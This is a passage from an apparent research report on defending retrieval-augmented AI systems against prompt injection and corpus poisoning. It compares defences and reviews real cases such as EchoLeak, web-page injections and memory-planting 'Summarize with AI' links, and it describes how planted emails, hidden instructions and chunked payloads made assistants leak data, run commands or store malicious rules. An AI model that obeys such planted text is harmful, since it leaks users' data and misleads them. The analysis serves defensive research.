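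Chang, Nikolić and colleagues include a dimension in their scheme only if an attack's category on that dimension changes what a defence must do. In their example, a planted document could make Microsoft's M365 Copilot store a malicious rule in its memory. Limits on untrusted documents can restrict what the document does at the time, but may not restrict the stored rule, which can come back later as if it were trusted guidance.

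Three of the four questions pass that test fairly easily. Orders and falsehoods need different treatment, for the reason just given. How an attack enters the system matters because a filter on users' messages doesn't check forum posts. And checking documents one at a time can miss an attack that exists only in their combination.

The question about rivals is harder to defend on these grounds. The shop wants to remove both "no returns" and "365 days", and would probably do so in the same way if the two authors were not rivals. Competition matters more to anyone measuring attacks, because a success rate measured with one attacker is a poor guide to the rate when rivals are present, as the PoisonArena results for white-box PoisonedRAG showed.

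## Which defences work against which threat?

Every defence relies on an assumption about the attack and may fail when that assumption is false. A filter that looks for instructions relies on the planted text containing them, and a vote among passages relies on honest answers outnumbering false ones. The customer's three forum posts defeat both defences because they contain no instructions and make up three of the five retrieved passages.

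### When the attack is an order

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. They can also build the system so that untrusted text can't trigger an action even if the model follows it.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, takes the second approach. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts values, such as a date or an address, from the retrieved text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each value came from and checks each action against the developer's rules before taking it.

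CaMeL limits what instructions in retrieved documents can do, but it doesn't stop the assistant from using false information in them. Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to email them the returns period. The program searches the documents, extracts the period and sends it. An instruction in a forum post to email the customer's address to a stranger can't add that step, because the model that wrote the program never read the post. But if the post gives the period as 365 days, the model that reads it may extract "365 days", and the program will send that to the customer.

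CaMeL doesn't stop every injected instruction. A post might still get the model that reads it to return a recommendation for an outside website instead of the time period it was asked for, unless the developer accepts only a number of days. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it wouldn't help if an attacker had altered that request, as in *PIDP-Attack*.

### The companies' own injection tests

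Evidence on training comes mainly from system cards, the documents in which AI companies report their safety tests of a model. In its card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic says that resistance to prompt injection improved more than any other area of agentic safety since Claude Opus 4.8. The main benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer, according to the Japanese news site TechFeed. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes.

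The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts. The figures for the other models, except Opus 4.8, come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
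| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, 15 of them would succeed against Sol with probability

$$1-(1-0.031)^{15}\approx 0.38,$$

but the measured figure is 20.0%. Some scenarios are therefore probably much easier to attack than others, and an average rate may say little about the shop's own assistant.

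The result for GPT-5.6 Luna also shows how much a model's measured resistance depends on the test. It was the weakest model in this table, but explicit orders succeeded against it in only 1.2% of cases in the *Divide and Inject* experiments.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, this strong result is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

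OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model resisted an average of 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so the test may favour defences against familiar kinds of attack.

Astra's failure rate of 0.21% can't be compared with Opus 5's 0.2% for a single attempt, because the companies used different attacks and scenarios. Comparisons were no easier in the spring, when VentureBeat found that Google had published no injection benchmark for Gemini and that OpenAI had reported one score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks.

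An older Anthropic system card, from February 2026, shows how much the setting can matter. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models have since done much better, but a low rate in one setting is still weak evidence of a low rate in another.

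These tests measure whether a model follows someone else's orders, not whether it accepts the claim in the post about 365 days. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) comes closer to testing that, because it gave models planted documents with harmful advice, such as how to switch off login checks. Across 15 scenarios, the attack succeeded 46.7% of the time with GPT-5.3, 60.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4. A second model classified only 6.7% of Sonnet's answers as violating safety rules, so the main measure may have counted some answers that mentioned the advice without endorsing it. The test is small and the models are older than Opus 5 and Astra, but it gives no reason to think that a model that resists orders will also resist bad information.

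### When honest answers outnumber false ones

RobustRAG defends against false evidence by processing retrieved passages separately. In its simplest form, it has the reader answer the question from each passage alone, then returns the most common answer. One persuasive passage therefore can't change how the reader interprets the others. A text such as CorruptRAG's, which presents the correct answer as outdated, gets only one vote.

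Suppose $m$ planted passages all give the same false answer and $b$ honest passages give the right one. Leaving aside other wrong answers, the right answer wins when

$$b>m,\qquad\text{where } b\le k-m.$$

With $k=5$ and three planted passages, at most two honest ones remain, so the right answer can't win. With two planted passages, it can win only if all three honest passages give it. The table shows these cases for the shop, along with the exposure-conditional ASR that Li and colleagues measured on Natural Questions.

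| Planted passages | Vote if every honest passage gives 30 days | Vote if only one does | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days wins 4–1 | 1–1 tie | 22.8% |
| 2 | 30 days wins 3–2 | 365 days wins 2–1 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 365 days wins 3–2 | 365 days wins 3–1 | 59.1% |

The jump at two planted passages makes sense because fewer than three of the top five passages supported the correct answer in most of the Natural Questions examples that Zhang and colleagues checked. A false answer can then win with two votes. The rate at three planted passages is well below 100%, presumably because the reader didn't always take the attacker's answer from a planted passage.

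ReliabilityRAG also relies on agreement. It draws a graph that links passages whose answers contradict each other, then looks for the largest set with no contradictions. When answers are short and either match or don't, that set is the largest group giving the same answer, so ReliabilityRAG gave the same result as taking the most common answer on every question in Li and colleagues' tests. The results are therefore a poor test of the full method, which can also give passages graded reliability scores.

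Overall, the agreement-based methods reduced exposure-conditional ASR from 57.6% to 51.2%, but accuracy without an attack fell by about a third, from 32.8% to 21.6%. Reading passages separately probably makes some questions harder to answer, because the reader can't use one passage to interpret another.

The overall result looks poor partly because all three planted passages often reached the reader. When the planted passages had to compete with the rest of the corpus for retrieval, they formed a majority of the retrieved passages for fewer questions, and the defences reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 51.3% to 41.7%. On HotpotQA, RobustRAG was slightly worse than no defence, with an ASR of 75.1% compared with 73.5%.

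None of this contradicts RobustRAG's mathematical guarantees, which apply only when enough honest evidence remains to outweigh a limited number of planted passages. Xu and colleagues report that, under these conditions, RobustRAG could guarantee correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions in one dataset, but only 31–38% when the model had to write the answer itself.

Rival attackers could help the honest passages by splitting the vote. If three rivals each plant one passage with a different false return period, two honest passages win by two votes to each rival's one. But the competing shop's three posts saying "no returns" would beat the customer's two, and together the five posts would leave no room for honest passages.

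### When planted passages form a cluster

Li and colleagues' own defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement among retrieved passages as a possible warning sign. Passages written to support the same claim and rank for the same question tend to resemble both the question and each other. CoordGuard looks for such a group and can remove it before the reader answers.

For each pair of passages it calculates

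$$W_{ij}=s(p_i,p_j)\,\min\{s(q,p_i),\,s(q,p_j)\}.$$

CoordGuard scores each pair of passages using two factors. The first is the similarity between the passages, and the second is the similarity between the question and whichever passage matches it less well. A pair scores highly only if the passages resemble each other and both fit the question. CoordGuard links the two passages in a pair if their score is unusually high for that question, and linked passages form a cluster. If there are several clusters, it chooses one based on how similar its passages are, how well they match the question and how many there are.

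In the shop's case, suppose the customer's three posts have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, the two honest passages have a similarity of 0.80 to each other, and each post has a similarity of 0.75 to each honest passage. Pairs of the customer's posts then score between 0.76 and 0.79, while every other pair scores between 0.59 and 0.63. CoordGuard links the three posts and removes them, and the reader answers from the two honest passages.

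CoordGuard doesn't check whether passages are true. Without an attack, five genuine passages about returns might also form a cluster, and CoordGuard could remove some of the best evidence. The version that always removes a cluster it finds acted on about 90% of questions without planted passages, and removed about half of the retrieved passages on average.

That version reduced exposure-conditional ASR from 57.6% to 16.7%, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 32.8% to 19.2%. In 80% of the cases where filtering made an answer worse, the cluster it removed held the only passages supporting the right answer. A second version removes the cluster only when its score exceeds a threshold set on clean questions. It keeps most of the accuracy but stops fewer attacks.

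| Defence on Natural Questions | Exposure-conditional ASR | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 32.8% |
| RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG | 51.2% | 21.6% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 31.3% | 29.9% |
| TrustRAG, also using the model's own knowledge | 27.0% | 21.7% |
| BiRD, which checks whether rankings are consistent | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| CoordGuard, always filtering | 16.7% | 19.2% |
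| CoordGuard, with a threshold | 33.1% | 31.5% |

CoordGuard's stricter version protects only slightly better than BiRD and is slightly less accurate. CoordGuard's advantage is clearer at high accuracy. When Li and colleagues adjusted BiRD to keep accuracy at about 30%, its ASR rose to 47.9%, while CoordGuard's stayed between 27% and 30%.

A lower attack success rate doesn't mean that users get the right answer. Of the questions to which the undefended system had given the attacker's answer, the system that always filtered answered 21.0% correctly, still gave the attacker's answer to 12.2%, gave another wrong answer to 60.8%, and declined to answer the rest. Replacing the removed passages with lower-ranked ones raised the share of correct answers to 40.2%. However, the test kept planted passages out of those lower ranks, which a real corpus wouldn't guarantee.

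CoordGuard is weakest against a single planted passage, since it removes only clusters of two or more. In a test that kept the question and honest evidence fixed, ASR was 21.3% with one planted passage, 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three. But ASR with one passage was 48.4% without a defence, so CoordGuard still cut it by more than half. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to the fact that a lone planted passage joins no cluster. Such a large reduction suggests that it often did join one, probably with honest passages on the same subject, which CoordGuard then removed as well.

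Giving each planted passage different support for the false answer didn't defeat CoordGuard, because the passages still resembled the question and each other. In the test closest to competing attackers, each of three planted passages gave a different wrong answer, and CoordGuard found a cluster in 94.4% of cases. The test tracked only one of the wrong answers, whose rate fell from 35.6% to 9.5% with CoordGuard, so the total rate of planted answers may be higher.

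Li and colleagues didn't test CoordGuard against arguments split into pieces, none of which states the conclusion. They also didn't test it against the doubting passages in *Divide and Doubt*, which did well against other defences that remove clusters. Attackers who chose texts to lower CoordGuard's score raised ASR by only a few points. But nobody has optimised an attack against the whole defended system, and Xu and colleagues note that few defence papers test attackers who know the defence.

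### Checks before a document enters the corpus

Blocking a planted document before it can be retrieved would be simpler than dealing with it afterwards. In an August 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, Pathak and Sharma argue that checks at that stage can't stop coordinated attacks if they use only embeddings.

The researchers start with an admission gate from their own earlier work. The gate counts how many of 5,570 sample questions would retrieve each new document, and rejects documents that rank for unusually many questions, as Zhong and colleagues' passages do. They set the limit so that the gate would wrongly reject about 1% of legitimate documents.

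A forum post about returns ranks for few questions, so the gate does not reject it. Ten planted documents could therefore take all ten slots in the experiments, and the reader repeated the planted claim for 88% of targets. The claim was a made-up code that the model couldn't contradict from its training, and the context contained no honest passages. The 88% is thus the attack's success rate when the attacker controls the whole context.

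The researchers next added checks on groups of documents that arrive together. One looked for unusually similar documents, and another for documents that would rank for the same sample questions. When the attacker adapted to these checks, the planted documents still held an average of 4.5 out of ten slots. Stricter checks removed the remaining planted documents only when they also flagged every legitimate batch of documents on a shared topic.

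A trained classifier, given the embeddings and their relation to the sample questions, did no better. It caught 4.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate uploads most similar to the attacks, so it could barely tell the two apart.

The 4.2% figure depends heavily on the legitimate uploads in the test. Pathak and Sharma placed batches of them in the same thinly covered regions of the embedding space that the attacks used. When they compared the attacks only with ordinary corpus content, the classifier separated the two perfectly. The 4.2% figure applies to a company that often adds documents on obscure subjects, and one that rarely does might catch far more attacks.

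The paper also contains a proof. Let $\mathcal A$ be the distribution of attack batches and $\mathcal B$ that of legitimate ones. For any check covered by the proof,

$$\text{share of attacks caught}-\text{share of legitimate batches flagged}\le \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal A,\mathcal B).$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If the distance were 0.05, a check that flagged 1% of legitimate batches could catch at most 6% of attacks.

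The proof assumes that attack batches and legitimate batches are the same size, and that the check uses only the embeddings of the documents in a batch and a fixed set of sample questions. The evidence that the distance is small comes from the experiments, not the proof.

The abstract's claim to defeat "every ingestion-time filter" is therefore too broad. A check of the documents' content could detect that a forum post gives 365 days while the shop's policy page gives 30. The proof doesn't cover such a check, and the paper doesn't test one. It does test a filter for unnatural wording, which missed ordinary, fluent text.

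### Checks when users ask

Pathak and Sharma also built a detector that works during retrieval, when it can observe which real users' questions retrieve a group of documents and how many different questions there are. They call this demand. A new page about a popular shoe should soon appear in the results for many questions about that shoe. Their planted documents were also new, but almost no question except the target one retrieved them.

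The detector therefore flags results dominated by recent documents that few other questions retrieve. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate new uploads, it caught 100% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The comparison with 4.2% shows how useful the extra information can be, but not that every check at retrieval beats every check at ingestion.

The demand signal is also weakest when many customers are at risk. Thousands of people ask about returns in different words, so posts about the 365-day period could quickly gain real demand. The detector should work better on the question about engraved gifts, where a false answer would reach fewer people. Pathak and Sharma acknowledge that popular targets, older planted documents and artificial queries could weaken the signal.

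### Searching by words as well as meaning

Hybrid retrieval changes how the retriever ranks passages by adding a keyword score, usually BM25. In Thornton's tests, the combined score was

$$\alpha\,\hat v(q,p)+(1-\alpha)\,\hat b(q,p),$$

where $\hat v$ is the embedding similarity and $\hat b$ the keyword score, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A smaller $\alpha$ gives keywords more weight.

Thornton ran 50 attacks on a corpus of 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Each attack used two documents, one containing harmful advice and a mostly ordinary-looking one that supported it. Both documents reached the top five in 38% of attacks when retrieval used embeddings alone, but in none when it was hybrid, at any of the three values of $\alpha$ tested. A program had tuned the documents to match the question's embedding, but they didn't contain enough of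 the question's words to rank highly in hybrid retrieval.

The defence was much less effective once the attacker aimed at both scores. In 25 further attacks on a sample of 2,000 documents, both planted documents were retrieved every time. Thornton gives the attack's success as 20% to 44%, but this counts an attack as successful only if the documents also stayed out of the results for most harmless questions. By this stricter measure, the original attack on embeddings alone succeeded 6% of the time. The paper is therefore wrong to compare 20–44% with 38% as evidence that hybrid retrieval still made the attack harder. Some of the increase from 6% may be due to the smaller collection.

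Hybrid retrieval made no difference on a sample of Wikipedia articles from the FEVER collection. The system retrieved both documents in all 25 attacks, with or without keywords. Thornton counts these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for harmless questions, but the documents would still have reached the reader.

Hybrid retrieval mainly blocks text tuned for embeddings alone. It is a weaker obstacle to a false post written in ordinary language, which will probably score well enough on keywords. For example, "Buyers have 365 days to return a product" shares several words with the customer's question.

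### Knowing where a passage came from

A provenance check uses a passage's source to decide whether the system should retrieve or believe it. The shop could store a source label with every passage and answer questions about returns only from pages that its own staff control. Forum posts would then have no effect on those answers, however many there were and even if a rival wrote them. The rule would also block orders in forum posts and arguments split across several posts, without the system having to recognise either.

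The results of *Whose Facts Win?* suggest that two agreeing forum posts might outweigh an official source label, so the shop needs to enforce the rule before the reader sees the passages.

Restricting sources can exclude useful ones. If the shop excludes every forum post, it may lose the best information on whether a shoe runs small. It could allow forum posts for questions about fit but not policy, although somebody would have to sort the questions correctly. A wiki is even harder to restrict, because staff and outsiders may have edited the same page.

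Identity checks also fail when an employee plants the document or an attacker steals a staff account. A cryptographic signature can show which account supplied a page and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the page is true. Pathak and Sharma add that open channels such as forums often lack systems for verifying who wrote what.

There is little research on these controls. Only four of the 56 defence papers in Xu and colleagues' survey describe defences that act mainly on the corpus, although most attacks begin there. Two of the four deal with the origin of documents, and the other two with tracing a bad answer back to the passages that caused it. Tracing comes too late to protect the first customer, but it can help the shop remove the posts before they mislead others.

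The survey also found only two defence papers that deal with unknown future questions, and both protect private data. None of the defences in the other papers was built mainly to stop an attacker who wants to influence the answers to whatever customers ask about a brand of shoe.

### How the defences compare

The percentages below come from different experiments, so a lower figure doesn't mean a better defence. "Untested" means none of these studies measured that case separately. Xu and colleagues list PoisonArena as a benchmark for comparing defences against competing attackers, but the studies of these defences didn't use it.

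| Defence | Prompt injection | Corpus poisoning with one document | Coordinated retrieval | Competing attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting actions (CaMeL) | Blocks unplanned actions by design, but trusts the user's query | Doesn't address false evidence | Should block actions from split orders; untested | Doesn't address false evidence |
| Training the model to resist orders | Opus 5: 2.0% ASR within 15 attempts; Astra: 99.79% average resistance | Untested | Results on split orders vary widely by model | Untested |
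| Agreement between passages (RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG) | Untested | 22.8% ASR | 51.9% ASR with two planted passages, 59.1% with three | Untested |
| Cluster removal (CoordGuard, always filtering) | Untested | 21.3% ASR | 6.7% ASR with two planted passages, 8.1% with three; untested on split arguments | 9.5% for one of three conflicting false answers |
| Embedding classifier at ingestion | Untested | Untested | Caught 4.2% when legitimate uploads closely resembled attacks | Untested |
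| Demand check at retrieval | Untested | Untested | Caught 100%, but weaker on popular questions | Untested |
| Hybrid retrieval | Untested | Untested | Both documents retrieved in 0% of attacks tuned to embeddings, 100% of those tuned to both scores | Untested |
| Source provenance | Should block orders from excluded sources; untested | Should block false evidence from excluded sources; untested | Should block excluded sources however many documents they plant; untested | Should block rivals without trusted access; untested |

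## Which of these attacks have been found outside the laboratory?

Website owners and companies are already trying to manipulate language models, mostly with prompt injection, but evidence that they succeed is much harder to find. Most documented successes against real products are demonstrations by security researchers. There is less evidence about planted falsehoods, and very little about coordinated retrieval or competing attackers.

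### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, warned Microsoft that an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data. Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. Microsoft finished its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and Aim Labs published its findings in June. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

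*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack worked. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions that read as if they were meant for the employee, and Microsoft's injection filter let it through. The employee didn't have to open the email. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with legitimate documents and follow the instructions. The model then put the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the information to the attacker. The email also included an instruction not to mention the email in the answer.

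EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection. It is also corpus poisoning, because the mailbox was part of the corpus that Copilot searched. Willison's post of the same title describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The systems at risk combine access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Blocking the image request would therefore have stopped this leak even if Copilot had obeyed the email.

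The EchoLeak attack needed no click, but the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, nevertheless describes the attack as needing no user interaction.

### One email for many questions

Ravia's team used a method it called "RAG spraying" to get the email retrieved. The aim was to match many different questions, not to fill several retrieval slots at once, as the name might suggest. The researchers wrote one long email, which they expected Copilot to split into chunks. Each section began with a subject that employees were likely to ask about, such as leave or joining the company, and then repeated the attack instructions.

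Suppose the email becomes $n$ chunks, $p_1$ to $p_n$, each with the complete instruction. If Copilot ranks passages by similarity, the instruction reaches the reader when the best chunk beats the entry bar set by the honest passages:

$$\max_j s(q,p_j)>c_k(q).$$

If the attacker had instead divided one instruction among the chunks, all of them would have to be retrieved. For $n\le k$, that requires

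$$\min_j s(q,p_j)>c_{k-n+1}(q).$$

Suppose an employee asks about leave and the system retrieves the five highest-scoring passages. The five best honest passages score 0.82, 0.79, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.71. The email's chunk about leave scores 0.78, and its two chunks about other subjects score 0.45 and 0.40. The system retrieves the chunk about leave, which contains the whole instruction. An instruction divided among the three chunks would fail, because all three would have to score above 0.76.

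Each section of the EchoLeak email contained both the text that matched a question and the full instruction, so the attack is not coordinated retrieval. Chunking can therefore help an attacker, although it weakened older attacks in tests by Nie and colleagues.

The team considered spreading altered copies of the text more evenly across the embedding space, but couldn't plan this because they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or even whether it searched by embedding. In their demonstration, plain headings on likely subjects were enough to get Copilot to retrieve the email, although Ravia gives no figure for how often this worked.

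SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a critical severity score of 9.3 for the EchoLeak flaw. The score doesn't measure whether anyone used the flaw to do damage. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, and Ravia reports that no customers were affected. EchoLeak is strong evidence that an outsider could have attacked a widely used retrieval system, but it isn't a known case of data theft.

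### Six more demonstrations

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues analyse six other publicly documented injections, all of them demonstrations against real products.

| System | What the attacker planted | How it reached the model | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent connected to GitHub | An instruction in a public report of a software problem | The user asked the agent to deal with the report | Published information from private projects |
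| Claude with an added skill, a file of instructions for a type of task | Invisible text in a copy of a legitimate skill | The user installed and ran the skill | Ran the attacker's command |
| Assistant in the Mac's command-line program | An instruction in one spreadsheet cell | The user asked about a customer in the spreadsheet | Sent out data from other rows |
| Claude operating a computer | A disguised command in a PDF of setup instructions | The user asked Claude to follow the PDF | Ran the command, after refusing a destructive one in plain form |
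| Microsoft 365 Copilot | An instruction in a document about Albert Einstein | The user asked for a summary | Stored a malicious rule that affected later conversations |
| Devin, a coding agent | Instructions on two web pages | The agent visited one page, which sent it to the other | Exposed its files to the internet |

In the first five cases, the user gave the system the text or asked the system to work on it, so the attacker didn't have to outrank honest passages. Chang, Bao and colleagues criticise experiments that leave out this competition, but some real tasks don't involve it either. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a reported problem expects the agent to read the report, and on a public project a stranger may have written that report.

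In the spreadsheet case, the model's answer contained hidden control characters, which the command-line program turned into a network request that sent the data. Because the model didn't use a tool to send it, a developer who checked only which tools the model called would have missed the leak.

The six cases in the table show that injection has worked on several types of product, including ones without a conventional retriever. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues chose the cases for their variety, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of attack is.

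### Instructions on public web pages

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a search for attacks tried outside research demonstrations. The search covered Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. The archive includes blogs and forums but leaves out most social media.

Google first searched for well-known phrases used in injections. Most matches were harmless, including research papers and security articles that quoted these phrases. Google then used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious text fitted the page around it, and people reviewed the results.

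Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as telling an AI system to change its tone. Some site owners wanted summaries to include useful context, and others wanted AI agents to stay away. One page had an instruction meant to send agents to another page that never finished loading. Businesses also planted instructions to make assistants promote them over other businesses. A smaller group of instructions was meant to steal data or delete files.

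Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Changes in which pages the archive copied may also have affected the figure.

Google describes most of the injections as unsophisticated. That may be true of the web as a whole, but a search for familiar phrases is likely to find crude attacks. Such a search would probably have missed text like the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned AI. Google acknowledges that its method can miss unusual wording.

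In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve cases on live websites. One page was written to make an agent buy running shoes, and another to get $5,000 sent to the attacker's account. A spa's website contained instructions for AI systems to write only positive reviews. Across all the injections Unit 42 detected, the most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%).

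The clearest criminal case was a scam advertisement for "military" glasses. The page contained 24 instructions, hidden in various ways, telling an automated ad checker to approve it. It also offered the glasses for sale to real people, so it was evidently more than an experiment. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against an ad checker in use.

That caveat fits poorly with Unit 42's claim that attackers have "actively weaponized" indirect injection. The claim holds if it means that criminals are trying it, but the evidence doesn't show that it works for them. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker wants, so a short instruction to delete a database counts as critical even if no model would follow it. Unit 42 gives the share of injections meant to get past content moderation as 9.5% in the text and 5.5% in a chart.

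*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by the security company Forcepoint, adds ten examples from live sites, including attempts to commit fraud and steal access keys. Forcepoint also searched for stock phrases, so its survey, like Google's, would miss attacks that don't use them.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as filling up with traps for AI agents. The surveys support the claim that such traps exist, but they provide little evidence of how often an agent encounters one. When Chang, Bao and colleagues tested malicious text with no special preparation, ordinary searches never returned it, though an agent sent directly to the page would still read it. Neither Google nor Unit 42 reports a user who lost money or data because of an instruction they found.

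### Links that ask an assistant to remember

Attempts aimed at ordinary users are better documented. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts meant to plant recommendations. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including one security vendor.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. Besides the request for a summary, the prompts Microsoft found contained instructions to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to favour it in future. An assistant that stored these instructions might treat them as the user's own preference, and could then give a biased answer when the user later asked which product to buy.

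Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but the company using it doesn't have to plant anything in a corpus. The instruction enters through the user's prompt, so it is a direct injection by this report's definitions, although the user is the victim and probably never sees the instruction. The text on the page can be completely honest, so a filter that checks retrieved documents would miss the attack.

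Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some behaviour people had reported earlier. Its examples of serious harm, such as a company signing an expensive contract on a biased recommendation, are invented. The study is strong evidence that businesses are attempting this, but it provides little evidence about the results.

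The method needs little skill, since ready-made tools add the buttons to a website. Microsoft suggests, without reporting a test, that an assistant told to trust a whole site may also give extra weight to comments and forum posts there. If the shop used such a button to promote itself, it could unintentionally make the customer's false post about a 365-day return period more convincing to the assistant.

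### False statements without instructions

The web surveys can't measure how often people plant false evidence, because Google and Forcepoint searched for text containing instructions. A page that only stated the wrong returns period would contain no instructions, so even a perfect search for them would miss it.

Unit 42 describes a phishing site that posed as a well-known betting company and displayed a visible notice claiming to be the official site in India and the only trusted source. Unit 42 classifies this as prompt injection, but the notice also works as false evidence, because a model that never followed instructions in retrieved text could still treat the site as official. The case shows a real attempt to mislead, although Unit 42 doesn't report that any assistant recommended the site.

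Journalists have gone further and changed AI search answers by publishing a fabricated web page. These tests show that false evidence can affect products in public use, but they are still demonstrations. A journalist can choose a subject with almost no other coverage, so the fabricated page has few genuine pages to outrank.

The same issue underlies a dispute over why chatbots sometimes repeat claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda sites. One explanation is that the network deliberately publishes material for AI systems to find. Another is that chatbots cite it when few other sources cover a subject.

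Both could be true, since deliberate seeding should work best where it has little competition. If the lack of other sources is the main cause, chatbots should repeat the network's claims mainly on obscure questions and stop when reliable pages on those questions appear. If they also repeat the claims on well-covered questions, a shortage of sources can't be the whole explanation. Neither result would show what the network intended, because a site written for human readers can also fill a gap in search results.

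Intent affects whether the case counts as corpus poisoning, but it makes less difference to the person who gets a false answer. It also matters whether the pages reached the chatbot through search or training, because removing them from a search index wouldn't undo anything the chatbot had already learned from them.

### Several documents or several attackers

The demonstration against Devin is the closest of these cases to coordinated retrieval, although the agent had to find only the first of the two pages by itself.

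The scam advertisement with 24 hidden instructions doesn't qualify, because they were all on one page and any one of them could have been enough. Unit 42 also found injections that split a command into pieces, a technique that made up 1.8% of the methods it recorded for getting past a model's safeguards. Unit 42 describes the pieces as being within a single page, so these injections resemble the main test in *Divide and Inject* more than an attack across several documents.

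Google's survey was also poorly suited to finding coordinated attacks, because Google judged suspicious text by how well it fitted the page it was on. Two pages that looked harmless but were dangerous together would probably not have stood out. The Pravda network might involve coordinated retrieval of the reinforcing kind if a chatbot retrieved the same claim from several of the network's sites. To find out, a tester would have to remove those pages one at a time and see whether the answer changed.

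There is even less evidence of attackers competing directly. Nestaas and colleagues experimented on real search products but controlled all the competing attackers. Microsoft's findings suggest some real rivalry, because with 31 companies in 14 industries, at least one industry had three or more of them. But companies in the same industry may not want the same customers, and Microsoft doesn't report two of them trying to influence the same person's assistant.

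A real contest between attackers would be hard to detect from outside. If the competing shop's posts pushed the customer's posts out of the results, someone testing the assistant would get the answer "no returns" and might conclude that there was only one attacker. The company running the assistant would be more likely to notice if it recorded both the passages the model read and those that narrowly missed the top five.
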